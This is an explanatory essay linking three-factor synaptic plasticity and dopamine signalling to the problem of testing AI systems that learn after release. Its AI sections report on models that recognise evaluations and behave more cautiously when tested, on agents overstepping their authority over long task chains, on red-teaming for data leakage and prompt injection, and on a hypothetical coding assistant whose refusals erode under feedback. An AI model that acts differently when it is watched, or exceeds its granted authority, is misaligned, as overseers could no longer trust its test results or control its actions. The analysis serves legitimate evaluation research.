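# Reward-Gated Synaptic Plasticity and the Testing of AI Systems That Learn After Release

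## Testing an AI system before release, and what the test assumes

Reward-gated synaptic plasticity is one way a brain learns. Nerve cells influence one another through junctions called synapses, whose strength can change with experience. Activity alone often leaves only a short-lived mark on a synapse, called an eligibility trace. If a signal such as the chemical dopamine arrives before the mark fades, the synapse undergoes a lasting change. Animals and people keep learning this way throughout their lives.

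Most widely used AI systems also consist of connections with adjustable strengths, but their developers do nearly all of the adjusting before release. Much of the safety testing happens just before release too. If AI systems start to learn in use, as animals do, testers can no longer assume that the system they tested is the one people get. How much we can learn about this problem from the brain depends on the details of both the brain and the testing, and testing is the easier place to begin.

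### From training to release

The strength of a connection is called its weight. In an artificial neural network, each weight is a stored number, and a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, has billions of them. During training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction of the next word in a text with the actual word, then slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Further training turns the model into an assistant, largely by rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with identical weights, describes a process broadly like this.

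When training ends, the developer saves a copy of the weights, called a snapshot. People then use a frozen model, whose weights don't change as they talk to it. To improve the model, the developer trains a new version separately and tests again.

Release-time evaluation tests the version of an AI system that is about to be released. Developers run dozens of benchmarks, each a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. OpenAI measures how often a model resists malicious instructions hidden in material from third parties, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a rate of 99.79%, up from 96.23%. Developers also have experts, known as red-teamers, try to make the system misbehave by any means they can think of. When OpenAI was preparing its "dots", agents that work on a user's behalf around the clock, red-teamers posed as coworkers and as marketplace websites to see whether a dot would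 hand over private data.

Outside organisations do some of this testing. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined a snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 using remote access and some information from Anthropic. It judged the snapshot a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR's observations date from September 23, and it notes that its later report calls this snapshot "Model 3 Early". Anthropic announced the model on November 9, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Customers therefore got the model nearly seven weeks after METR's observations, possibly after some further training. For the earlier 5.1 models, Anthropic ran the evaluations in its system card on the final snapshots unless it specified otherwise, which mostly avoids this difference between the tested and released models.

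Developers publish the results in a report called a system card or model card. Anthropic's card for the 5.1 models runs to more than 200 pages, and decisions depend on it. For example, the company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one, and chose its safeguards with that in mind. OpenAI amended the Astra card on three separate days in its first month, once to correct scores from a misconfigured test, and warns that figures published at a model's launch describe the version it evaluated at the time.

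### Sameness over time and across users

Relying on a test result months later assumes that the same input yields the same odds of each possible output, whenever it arrives and whoever sends it. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues call this assumption temporal and user invariance in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026). The output itself can still vary, because language models choose their words partly at random. If a tester sends a frozen system the same dangerous request five hundred times, the responses are in effect a sample of what every customer would get from the same words.

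Their notation shows where this fails once a system learns. Let *z*<sub>s,t</sub> stand for everything inside the system that can affect its answers after turn *t* of session *s*: the weights, any stored notes, the conversation so far. The output to an input *x* is then a random draw from

*p*( · | *z*<sub>s,t</sub>, *x* ).

In a frozen system, *z*<sub>s,t</sub> always equals *z*<sub>0,0</sub>, its value at release, so only *x* matters. In a learning system, an update rule computes the next state from the present state, the latest input and output, and any feedback. The tester sampled the system at *z*<sub>0,0</sub>, but the user meets it at *z*<sub>s,t</sub>. To work out *z*<sub>s,t</sub>, the tester needs the update rule, which the developer may well know, and the whole sequence of inputs and feedback. Nobody knows that sequence in advance, partly because what people type next depends on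 what the system has just told them.

Even tests of frozen systems may be unreliable. Pacchiardi and colleagues point to well-documented doubts about how far evaluation results predict behaviour in real use. They add that even a small change can make an already fragile estimate useless.

They distinguish three levels of learning after release, plus the frozen system, according to what carries the learning. A frozen system carries nothing from one query to the next, like a model that answers each exam question in a fresh context window. "Frozen" is stricter here than in "frozen model", which means only that the weights don't change, so a frozen model can be part of a system that learns.

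This can happen through learning within a session. The model works from the text in its context window, which fills up as a conversation goes on. If a user mentions at the start that her company writes dates with the day first, the chatbot can do so for the rest of the conversation, but the next conversation starts without that information.

The agents in *Learning on the Job* (2026) run on two existing models with fixed weights, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5. During a task, they have only their tools and the conversation. Feedback comes afterwards, either as a weak signal, such as a customer confirming that a problem is solved, or, after a failure, as the correct sequence of actions. Since the weights cannot change, anything the agent keeps for later tasks must be stored in a memory outside the model.

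At the last level, the weights themselves change while the system is in use. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite several research methods that update weights this way. The coding assistant described below is hypothetical and uses the same idea.

It also matters whether users share what the system learns. If a developer gives each user a separate memory or set of weights, there are soon as many different systems as users, and the system is no longer the same across users or over time. If the developer pools everyone's experience into one model, all users still get the same weights on any given day, but those weights change over time. New versions and deliberate retraining by a customer fall outside this scheme because somebody decides on those changes and can test the result.

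Length of use can matter even when the weights stay fixed. OpenAI ran its dots through chains of tasks in which the limits of their authority kept changing, often unannounced. With five tasks between the first and the last, testers flagged 8.6% of runs, mostly for modest oversteps such as carrying information from one job into an unrelated one. With ten, they flagged 19.7%. A longer chain offers more chances to slip, and a constant risk per task would by itself raise 8.6% to about 14 to 16%. Only the rest of the increase needs another explanation, such as deterioration over the chain.

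### A test report that goes out of date

Fazl Barez, one of Pacchiardi's co-authors, describes a hypothetical coding assistant called CodeBot in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malicious software and explains why, gives limited help with exploiting known security holes and includes warnings, and writes code that is secure by default. CodeBot passes and goes on sale. After that, its weights change whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects one of its suggestions.

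Over the next six months, CodeBot gets better at exploiting vulnerabilities because its customers include security researchers, who often discuss them for legitimate reasons. Other customers push back when it refuses a request. Most of them are legitimate or just irritated, but if the update rule favours whatever satisfies users, CodeBot gradually refuses less. This happens without an attack or a decision by the company. The evaluators' report still accurately describes the snapshot they tested, but it no longer describes the product in use.

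This thought experiment depends on a particular update rule. If the developer trained the system only on whether its code ran correctly, the training would no longer directly reward saying yes, though the system's skill with exploits might still grow. The example does show that a test report can become outdated even when everyone acts in good faith. This kind of learning "evades" a release-time evaluation only in the sense that the system changes after the test, which implies no intent to deceive.

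Barez also raises the possibility that CodeBot might learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask and answer them more cautiously. This is a different problem, because a system can do that without learning anything after release. According to a press release for the International AI Safety Report carried by AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can already tell evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. The test result is then misleading from the start, whereas CodeBot's other changes would make an initially accurate result out of date.

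### A learner without a release date

A brain, unlike a language model, has no separate phases of training and deployment. If a language model encounters two seemingly contradictory facts during training, the algorithm adjusts its weights and the resolution stays. In a conversation with a customer, the model may reason its way to the same resolution, but its weights don't change, so the resolution is lost when the conversation ends. A person's brain can store the answer in its synapses whether they work it out at school or at work thirty years later. Ordinary life depends heavily on this ability, as shown by people who can no longer form lasting new memories and who can talk with a visitor but later have no memory of them.

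Brains can also hold information for a few seconds in ongoing activity, probably without lasting changes to their synapses, which is roughly comparable to a model's context window. They also learn faster at some ages than at others. But a brain's synaptic weights never become permanently fixed, so there is no obvious time to run a definitive test.

### The argument in four steps

Put together, these considerations suggest an argument about AI systems that learn in use:

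1. Brains rewire themselves under the influence of reward throughout life.
2. A test describes a learner only as it was when the test took place.
3. Some AI systems learn, or will learn, in a relevantly similar way.
4. So tests at release cannot, on their own, assess those systems.

Taken literally, the claim about tests is close to a truism, and the disagreement is over how much it matters. Developers already test more than the version they release, including copies without the safety training and copies with extra training in risky subjects. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider the objection that these tests map the behaviour a system could develop later, and answer that they leave out the particular experiences the system will have in use. That seems right, but whether those experiences usually produce behaviour that the altered copies have not already shown is an empirical question.

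More people would contest the claim about AI systems. Barez himself wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not reached the most advanced models, and guessed that it was still fairly far off. *Position* (2026) similarly reports that agents trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward) typically stop learning once they are in use, even though they keep receiving feedback, such as completed rides for a ride-sharing platform or accepted suggestions for a coding assistant. It argues that such agents should keep learning, which is a reason to expect more agents that do.

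The definition of continual learning is also disputed. Barez excludes stored memory, arguing that a developer can delete a harmful document but cannot reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. His paper with Pacchiardi counts both stored memory and changes to the weights. The premise is already true of ordinary products under the broader definition, but is mostly a forecast under the narrower one. "Relevantly similar" also needs its own argument, because a notebook of past mistakes and a strengthened synapse may have little in common except that both outlast the event.

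Some would object to this conclusion, saying that filters running constantly on a system's outputs can catch whatever the release tests missed. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that a filter may miss newly learned abilities or detect them too late. In her February 2026 slides, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan agrees that results from a static model cannot be assumed to hold for one that keeps changing, and adds that current evaluations cost too much to repeat continually. But she also suggests that if researchers solved continual learning "in the right ways", a system might take in new knowledge while its fundamental values stayed the same, and she asks her audience whether they agree. If she is right, a test of those values at release could stay informative for a long time.

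Few dispute that adult brains change with experience, or that reward influences the change. It is still unclear how much of the change depends on a reward signal, and how firmly other processes hold the rest in place. The argument about testing doesn't require the brain, because a system can change after its test whether or not it resembles an animal. The comparison is useful only if it helps explain how such systems change, and that depends on what happens at the synapse.

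## The three-factor rule: how reward changes a synapse

A nerve cell communicates by firing spikes, electrical pulses that last a few milliseconds at most. At an excitatory synapse, each spike releases a chemical called glutamate, which briefly raises the voltage of the receiving cell. A stronger synapse produces a larger rise, so experimenters can measure a synapse's strength, or weight, by sending a test pulse and recording the response. Many of these synapses sit on spines, tiny bumps on the receiving cell's branches. Stronger synapses tend to have bigger spines, so some experimenters measure the spine instead.

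### Hebbian learning and late rewards

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one cell repeatedly helps make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. Neuroscientists now call a learning rule Hebbian if it needs two factors: activity in the sending cell and a suitable state of the receiving cell, usually a spike or a raised voltage. Neither factor alone changes the strength of the connection.

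Whether a synapse strengthens or weakens can depend on timing differences of hundredths of a second. In *Retroactive modulation of spike timing-dependent plasticity by dopamine*, Brzosko and colleagues (2015) worked with slices of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, from young mice. They stimulated the fibres leading to a cell, made the cell fire 10 milliseconds later, and repeated this pairing 100 times. The cell's response to a test pulse grew to 182% of its original size. When they instead made the cell fire 20 milliseconds before the input arrived, the response shrank to 61%. A rule like this strengthens inputs that arrive just before the cell fires, and so could have helped to make it fire.

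It is much less useful for identifying inputs that led to a reward. In *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* (2018), Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues give the example of a baby reaching for a bottle of milk. Each attempt takes about a second, and only the third succeeds. By the time the baby tastes the milk, the spikes that produced the successful movement are long over. The brain has to strengthen the synapses behind that movement, preferably without giving equal credit to those that produced the two failed attempts. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, or the distal reward problem.

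### The two equations

The three-factor rule splits the change into two stages: joint activity in the two cells sets the eligibility trace, and a third factor, such as dopamine, then changes the weight. The idea goes back to the 1960s, long before anyone could test it. Gerstner and colleagues write it as a pair of equations. The trace follows

d*e*<sub>ij</sub>/d*t* = *η* *f*<sub>j</sub>(*x*<sub>j</sub>) *g*<sub>i</sub>(*y*<sub>i</sub>) − *e*<sub>ij</sub>/*τ*<sub>e</sub>

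and the weight follows

d*w*<sub>ij</sub>/d*t* = *e*<sub>ij</sub> *M*<sup>3rd</sup>(*t*).

*j* labels the sending cell and *i* the receiving cell. The left side of the upper equation is the rate at which the trace, *e*<sub>ij</sub>, changes. On the right, *x*<sub>j</sub> is the sending cell's activity, such as the amount of glutamate it has just released, and *y*<sub>i</sub> is the receiving cell's state, such as its voltage. The functions *f*<sub>j</sub> and *g*<sub>i</sub> convert these into numbers and can differ between cell types. For example, *g*<sub>i</sub> might be zero until the voltage passes a threshold. Because the equation multiplies the two numbers, the trace grows only when both cells contribute. The learning rate *η* sets how much a given amount of joint activity adds to the trace. The last term makes the trace fade, and after *τ*<sub>e</sub> seconds without further joint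 activity about 37% of it is left.

In the lower equation, *w*<sub>ij</sub> is the weight and *M*<sup>3rd</sup>(*t*) is the third factor's level at time *t* relative to its usual level. In many models it stands for reward minus expected reward. The weight changes at a rate equal to the trace multiplied by *M*<sup>3rd</sup>, so if either is zero, the weight does not change. If the third factor falls below its usual level, *M*<sup>3rd</sup> is negative and a synapse with a positive trace gets weaker. Most conventional Hebbian models omit this multiplication, and a change in the trace becomes a change in the weight immediately.

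*M*<sup>3rd</sup> has no *i* or *j* index because dopamine cells branch widely and reach a great many synapses at once. The signal changes only the synapses that have a trace. Some will have one by coincidence, but over many trials the synapses whose activity regularly comes before a reward gain the most.

Suppose joint activity leaves a trace of 1, *τ*<sub>e</sub> is one second, and a brief pulse of dopamine has a size (level times duration) of 0.5. If the pulse comes one second after the activity, the trace has faded to 0.37 and the weight rises by 0.37 × 0.5, or about 0.18. After four seconds, the trace has faded to 0.018 and the same pulse adds only about 0.009, a twentieth as much. If no pulse comes, the trace disappears and the weight doesn't change.

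The same arithmetic shows why the trace should last about as long as the action. Suppose the baby's attempts come a second apart and the pulse arrives just as the third ends. With a *τ*<sub>e</sub> of one second, the synapses behind the three attempts gain 0.07, 0.18 and 0.5. With a *τ*<sub>e</sub> of ten seconds, they gain 0.41, 0.45 and 0.5, so the synapses behind the failed attempts strengthen nearly as much as those behind the successful one. With a *τ*<sub>e</sub> of a tenth of a second, a pulse that came one second late would barely change the synapses. Reasoning like this led theorists to expect that traces for simple actions last between about 0.2 and 2 seconds. They mostly built this range into their models as an assumption, since there was hardly any data.

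### Dopamine in the striatum

The striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps to select actions, receives both processed sensory information and dopamine, so it is a natural place to look for a trace. Yagishita and colleagues (2014), in *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity of dendritic spines*, tested single spines in striatal tissue from mice. They used light to release glutamate next to a spine and made the cell fire three spikes immediately afterwards, repeating this ten times in about a second. They also used light to make the dopamine fibres release dopamine in a burst of about a third of a second. After 15 rounds, they measured the spine again.

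The spine grew only if the dopamine came between 0.3 and 2 seconds after the glutamate. Dopamine given before the pairing, or about five seconds after it began, had no effect. Yagishita and colleagues traced this narrow window to the chemistry of the cell's thin outer branches. Dopamine leads to the production of a messenger molecule that switches on an enzyme, protein kinase A. Other enzymes in these branches destroy the messenger so quickly that protein kinase A becomes active only when the dopamine is well timed.

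Shindou and colleagues (2018) objected in *A silent eligibility trace enables dopamine-dependent synaptic plasticity for reinforcement learning* that the dopamine in this experiment came during the pairing, so no trace had to outlast the activity. That is true of the largest effect, which occurred when dopamine began 0.4 seconds before the pairing ended. But Gerstner and colleagues read the same data as showing some growth even when dopamine began one second after the pairing ended.

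Shindou and colleagues included a silent gap in their own experiment. In slices of striatum from adult mice, they paired a single input with three spikes in the receiving cell, 60 times at ten-second intervals. They focused on cells with the D1 type of dopamine receptor, the molecule through which dopamine acts on a cell. Without dopamine, the pairing weakened these synapses by 32%. They then added dopamine in a chemically "caged" form, which does nothing until a flash of ultraviolet light frees it. A flash two seconds after each pairing cancelled the weakening. Flashes made no difference when they came two seconds before the pairing, at the same moment, or four seconds after.

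To test whether dopamine was only preventing the weakening, the researchers repeated the experiment with a drug that blocks the weakening on its own. Dopamine at two seconds now strengthened the synapses by 27%, and at the other times it again had no significant effect. So strengthening and weakening can occur in the same synapses at once and hide each other. However, the strengthening is less well supported than dopamine's cancelling of the weakening. The evidence for it comes from seven cells, and the paper's test statistic (*t* = 2.16 with 12 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a two-sided *p*-value of about 0.05, not the printed 0.009.

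Dopamine failed at the moment of pairing, which conflicts with the equations. In the equations, the trace is largest right after the joint activity, so dopamine should work best then. The dopamine peaked only 0.4 seconds after the flash, when the trace should still have been large, so this delay doesn't explain the failure. A trace that builds up for about a second before fading would fit these results better. The equations are a useful first approximation, but we shouldn't expect them to be accurate at every delay.

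### Separate traces for strengthening and weakening

The cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has traces too, but something other than dopamine sometimes acts on them. He, Huertas and colleagues studied these traces in *Distinct Eligibility Traces for LTP and LTD in Cortical Synapses* (2015), where LTP means the lasting strengthening of a synapse and LTD its lasting weakening. They stimulated two separate sets of fibres leading to the same cell in a slice of visual cortex. One set always fired 10 milliseconds before the cell did, and the other 10 milliseconds after. After 200 pairings, neither set of synapses had changed in strength.

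The result was different when the experimenters puffed a chemical onto the slice for ten seconds immediately after the pairings. Noradrenaline, which the brain releases during arousal, strengthened only the synapses that had fired before the cell, while serotonin weakened only those that had fired after it. Neither chemical had a lasting effect on synapses that had not gone through the pairing. Dopamine had no effect in the visual cortex, which naturally has very little of it, but it strengthened synapses in the prefrontal cortex, which has plenty.

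He and colleagues then varied the delay. Noradrenaline was about half as effective when it came five seconds late and had no effect at ten seconds. Serotonin already had no effect at five. A single trace with a single time constant can't produce this pattern, so a model of the cortex seems to need two versions of the trace equation, one for strengthening and one for weakening. In a computer model in the same paper, the mismatch between the two traces let a network learn when to expect a reward and then stop changing, instead of strengthening its connections indefinitely.

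### Longer delays in the hippocampus

Brzosko and colleagues found a much longer window in the hippocampus. They used the pairing that normally weakens a synapse, with the cell firing 20 milliseconds before the input, and washed dopamine over the slice afterwards. If the dopamine began within a minute of the last pairing, the synapses ended up at 169% of their original strength instead of about 61%. If it began after ten minutes, it returned them to roughly their original strength, and after 30 minutes it had no effect.

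This worked only if the experimenters kept stimulating the synapses gently while the dopamine was present. When they paused the stimulation until the dopamine had washed out, the synapses weakened as usual. Shindou and colleagues argue that such a synapse has no true eligibility trace, because a trace should carry the information across a gap with no activity. Gerstner and colleagues suggest that the process may have more to do with making an existing change last than with learning from reward. Brzosko and colleagues anticipated such objections, noting that animals and people can learn from rewards that come much later than a trace of one or two seconds would allow. That is true, but the brain could bridge these long delays by other means, such as activity that continues in a network of cells until the reward arrives. Gerstner and colleagues accept that such mechanisms may work alongside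 traces.

In *Behavioral time scale synaptic plasticity underlies CA1 place fields* (2017), Bittner, Milstein and colleagues observed plasticity over seconds in living animals. Many cells in the hippocampus fire only when an animal is in one spot, known as the cell's place field. While mice ran laps on a treadmill, they recorded from cells that had no place field. At a chosen spot, they injected current to set off a plateau potential, a large and unusually long rise in voltage. After about five laps with these injections, the cell had a place field. When a plateau potential occurred naturally, one or two laps were often enough.

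The new place fields began where the mouse had been almost four seconds before the plateau potential. They were also wider if the mouse had been running faster at the time. This would be expected if the cell strengthens every input from the last few seconds, because a faster mouse covers more ground in those seconds. In slices, five pairings of weak input with a plateau potential roughly tripled synaptic strength. The effect remained significant when the input came nearly four seconds before the plateau potential or up to two seconds after it.

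Researchers disagree about whether this is a three-factor rule. Bittner and colleagues, who applied no dopamine, call it non-Hebbian because the inputs came far too early or too late to have caused the cell's response. In Gerstner and colleagues' account, the input and the slight rise in voltage it produces set a trace, and the plateau potential is the third factor. They must also assume that the plateau potential's effect lasts about a second, to explain why it still works when it comes before the input. The two accounts make different predictions for a single active synapse that hardly changes the cell's voltage. Gerstner and colleagues expect no trace and therefore no strengthening, whereas in Bittner and colleagues' model, activity in the sending cell is enough to mark the synapse.

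### When the clock starts

The experimenters started timing at different points, so we can't compare their time windows directly and conclude that the trace lasts about two seconds in one region and a minute in another.

| Experiment | Third factor | Delay counted from | Effective | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yagishita and colleagues, striatum | Dopamine | Start of a one-second series of pairings | 0.3 to 2 s | Before the pairing; about 5 s |
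| Shindou and colleagues, striatum | Dopamine | Each single pairing | 2 s | −2, 0 and 4 s |
| He and colleagues, cortex, strengthening | Noradrenaline | End of 200 pairings | 0 s; about half the effect at 5 s | 10 s |
| He and colleagues, cortex, weakening | Serotonin | End of 200 pairings | 0 and 2.5 s | 5 s |
| Brzosko and colleagues, hippocampus | Dopamine for over 10 minutes | End of 100 pairings | Within 1 minute | 30 minutes; at 10 minutes it only undoes the weakening |
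| Bittner and colleagues, hippocampus | Plateau potential, on one reading | The weak input | From about 2 s before to nearly 4 s after | Longer gaps |

The window that Yagishita and colleagues found looks much shorter when counted from the end of the pairing, running from about −0.7 seconds to 1 second. In the hippocampal slices, the pairings took more than eight minutes, so the earliest were already eight minutes old when the dopamine began. The dopamine then stayed for over ten minutes, so the experiment shows how late the dopamine could start and still have an effect, but not when it acted.

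The cleanest measurements give every pairing its own dose of neuromodulator at its own delay, as Shindou et al. did. He et al. ran a similar experiment in which they made the slice release its own noradrenaline for one second after each of 40 pairings, and the synapses grew stronger. In the same slices, synapses whose pairings came ten seconds away from the noradrenaline did not change.

Even allowing for the different clocks, the traces differ in how long they last. Gerstner and colleagues don't see this as a problem, since a brain region that deals with slower events may need a longer-lasting trace. But if theorists can choose both a different *τ*<sub>e</sub> for each region and what counts as the third factor, the general framework becomes hard to refute. The specific prediction of 0.2 to 2 seconds for simple actions was easier to refute, and the results from the striatum roughly match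 it.

### Two synapses that look alike

The most important result for anyone who wants to test a learner is that pairing can change a synapse in a way that measuring its strength does not detect. When He and colleagues paired activity 200 times and added no chemical, test pulses gave the same responses as before. Yet noradrenaline straight after the pairing would have lastingly strengthened these synapses, and it did not strengthen synapses that had been through no pairing.

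Suppose two synapses, A and B, each have a weight of 1. Synapse A has just taken part in joint activity and has a trace of 1, while B has been idle and has a trace of 0. A test pulse produces the same response at both. If a dopamine pulse of size 0.5 arrives a second later, A's weight rises to 1.18 and B's stays at 1. If no dopamine arrives, both weights stay at 1, and measuring them later won't show that the traces once differed.

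A synapse's measured strength can even lead to a wrong prediction about whether it will strengthen or weaken. In the hippocampal slices, the same pairing left a synapse at about 61% of its original strength without dopamine, but at 169% when dopamine followed within a minute. Someone who knew only that the pairing weakens synapses would have wrongly predicted weakening in the cases with dopamine.

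The trace does have a physical form. For two to four seconds after pairing, Shindou and colleagues detected an electrical signature of certain glutamate receptors that let calcium into the cell. A drug that blocks these receptors prevented the strengthening. But the signature was still present at four seconds, when dopamine no longer worked, so these receptors cannot be the whole trace. Another candidate is CaMKII, an enzyme that calcium switches on and that stays active for a while afterwards. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *A critical role for CaMKII in behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity* that the seconds-long plasticity of the hippocampus was severely impaired in mice with a mutation that alters the enzyme's timing. An experimenter might therefore be able to read the trace directly with the right instruments, but not with a test pulse.

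Even a complete record of a brain's synaptic weights would therefore leave out part of its state. In Pacchiardi and colleagues' notation, the traces belong in the internal state *z* along with the weights. A trace may have no effect on the next answer but can still affect a later one by determining which weights change in between. The traces are probably a smaller obstacle to prediction than future feedback. Most of the traces described above last only seconds, so at any moment they cover only a few seconds of experience, whereas future dopamine release depends on everything that will happen to the animal.

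### Outside the slice

Most of this evidence comes from slices, thin pieces of brain that experimenters keep alive in a dish for a few hours. Slices let experimenters control the timing of each event, but animals don't normally experience a hundred identical pairings followed by ten minutes of dopamine. He and colleagues acknowledged that puffing chemicals onto a slice at high concentration may not resemble normal conditions, so they also tested the tissue's own noradrenaline and serotonin.

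Researchers first demonstrated synaptic traces in insects and only later in slices of mammalian brain, according to *Norepinephrine potentiates and serotonin depresses visual cortical responses by transforming eligibility traces*. That paper reports that noradrenaline increases responses in the living visual cortex and serotonin reduces them, which agrees with the results from slices. Shindou and colleagues discuss a 2017 experiment on the striatum, in which Fisher and colleagues combined a delayed sensory stimulus with stimulation of a dopamine-producing region in anaesthetised rats. Plasticity changed much as expected if synapses held a trace. However, the cells received other input throughout, so the experiment had no silent gap.

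The hippocampal findings have the best support from awake animals. In *All-optical physiology resolves a synaptic basis for behavioral timescale plasticity*, Fan, Kim and colleagues (2023) used light to activate individual cells while mice moved through a virtual environment. Cells activated at a particular place went on to represent that place stably. But none of these experiments followed a single synapse in an awake animal from joint activity, through a silent gap, to a natural burst of dopamine and a lasting change in weight. The full sequence still has to be pieced together from several preparations.

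Dopamine is also less central than the phrase "reward-gated" suggests. Noradrenaline and serotonin can act as third factors, and theorists suggest that surprise or novelty could play the same role as reward. Some plasticity may not need dopamine. When Shindou and colleagues weakened synapses in the striatum by pairing alone, they detected no dopamine release.

It is hard to be sure of this in other cases, because a slice can supply a third factor that the experimenters didn't intend. Brzosko and colleagues found that making a cell fire 10 milliseconds before its input strengthened the synapses to 202% of their original strength, although most earlier work would have predicted weakening. When they blocked the dopamine receptors, the same pairing weakened the synapses to 72%. The stimulation had apparently released some of the slice's own dopamine. Shindou and colleagues repeated the stimulation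 used in two other laboratories' experiments and found that it also released dopamine. Some results that look like two-factor learning may therefore involve three factors, which could explain some of the contradictions between laboratories.

Synapses in the striatum can change quickly without any reward from an experimenter, as a recent experiment with sticky tape shows. In *Striatal endocannabinoids drive one-shot learning* (Piette, Hubert and colleagues, 2026), mice explored an arena with a loose piece of tape on the floor, sticky side up. Each mouse got stuck to the tape and pulled it off. In a group of 56 mice, 71% touched the tape within the first 15 seconds the first time, but only 29% did so when they met a new piece a day or more later. Other groups still avoided the tape after a month. Mice that had met tape without glue showed no such change.

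The experimenters also measured how strongly the striatum responded to input from the cortex. A day after the encounter, the response had grown in about half of the mice, and nearly all of those mice had been in contact with the tape for 20 seconds or less. Learning after a brief contact depended on endocannabinoids, the brain's own cannabis-like chemicals. When the experimenters deleted the receptor for these chemicals from the relevant cells in the cortex, only 18% of mice avoided the tape after a brief contact, compared with 63% of normal mice. Mice that struggled with the tape for longer learned about equally well with or without the receptor, presumably by another mechanism.

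But deleting one type of dopamine receptor, D2, from the same cells also impaired the learning, so this is not a case of learning without dopamine. The experimenters didn't vary when the dopamine arrived, so the experiment doesn't test the eligibility trace either. And although they gave no reward or punishment, being stuck to tape may be unpleasant enough to act as a punishment. The mice's stress hormones did not rise significantly on average, but in a small group of eight, those with higher levels afterwards avoided the tape more.

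The exact form of the rule is also unsettled, even in the striatum. Sosis and Rubin (2025), in *Distinct dopaminergic spike-timing-dependent plasticity rules are suited to different functional roles*, compared three versions mathematically and in simulations. All three multiply decaying traces by a dopamine signal but differ in how a synapse's current weight affects the size of the change. The version based most closely on striatal recordings did well at learning which of two actions to choose but poorly at learning how much reward to expect. None of the three did well at both, so Sosis and Rubin predict that different parts of the striatum use different rules.

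## What dopamine signals, and what happens when the signal is altered

Dopamine can determine whether a recently active synapse strengthens or weakens, so what an animal learns depends on what makes dopamine rise and fall. The standard view is that dopamine signals reward prediction error, but several recent experiments are hard to reconcile with this view.

### The reward prediction error

A reward prediction error measures how much better or worse things have just gone than the animal expected. In symbols,

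*δ*<sub>t</sub> = *r*<sub>t</sub> + *γV*(*s*<sub>t+1</sub>) − *V*(*s*<sub>t</sub>).

Here *r*<sub>t</sub> is the reward received at step *t*. *V*(*s*<sub>t</sub>) is the future reward the animal expected in the situation it has just left, and *V*(*s*<sub>t+1</sub>) is what it expects in the new one. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. This discounting hardly matters over a few seconds, so we can set *γ* to 1.

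Suppose a light comes on, and 80% of the time a drop of juice worth 1 follows. An animal that has learned this expects 0.8. If the juice comes, the error is 1 − 0.8 = +0.2. If it doesn't, the error is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. The light itself also produces an error of +0.8, because it comes without warning and raises the animal's expectation from 0 to 0.8.

The error after the light is +0.2 on four trials out of five and −0.8 on the fifth, so the errors cancel out over many trials. Each trial still changes the weights slightly, but learning stops on average. If the juice starts to arrive every time, the errors no longer cancel, and learning resumes until the animal expects 1. If dopamine signalled reward itself instead of the error, every drop of juice would keep strengthening the synapses that had just been active, no matter how familiar the juice had become.

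In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague matched this formula from machine learning research to recordings from dopamine cells in monkeys. The cells fired a burst when juice came unexpectedly. Once a monkey had learned that a cue came before the juice, the cells fired the burst at the cue instead of at the juice. If the juice didn't come, they fired less than usual at the moment it was due.

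*The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine*, a 2025 review, traces much of the field's current thinking to that paper. It adds that such measurements cannot by themselves establish that dopamine causes learning. The slice experiments provide causal evidence at the synapse but don't show what makes dopamine rise and fall in a living animal.

### Rival accounts of the signal

An animal could also learn backwards, by waiting for a reward and then working out what tends to come before it, instead of learning what usually follows a light. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022), Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed that dopamine supports this kind of learning. In one of their experiments, mice received drops of sugar water at random times with no cue. The dopamine response to each drop grew with experience, as the backward-learning model predicted. If dopamine signalled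 a prediction error, the response should have stayed the same, or shrunk as the mice came to expect sugar in that place.

*Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) summarises a model in which an animal's memory of an event fades more slowly when rewards are further apart. This memory is different from the eligibility trace at a synapse, which usually fades within seconds.

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (February 2026) reports that animals learned more from each reward in direct proportion to the time between rewards, as the backward-learning model predicts. An animal rewarded every ten minutes would learn about as much in an hour as one rewarded every minute, from a tenth of the rewards. The total training time needed stayed about the same while the number of experiences varied twentyfold. Standard prediction-error models that ignore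 the time between trials can't explain this. The paper notes that a learning rate that depends on the interval could be added to these models, so the result is better evidence against the usual versions of the theory than against the idea of a prediction error.

The two sides also disagree about experiments in which a cue still predicts a reward but extra rewards arrive without it. The extra rewards weaken the animal's response to the cue. Qian and colleagues found that the response weakened less when a second cue signalled the extra rewards than when nothing did, and took this as support for forward prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) argues that the animals may have treated the two cues as partly the same, in which case rewards after the second cue would have protected the response to the first. That could well be true, but the dispute now depends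 on how animals generalise between cues, which the original experiment was not designed to measure.

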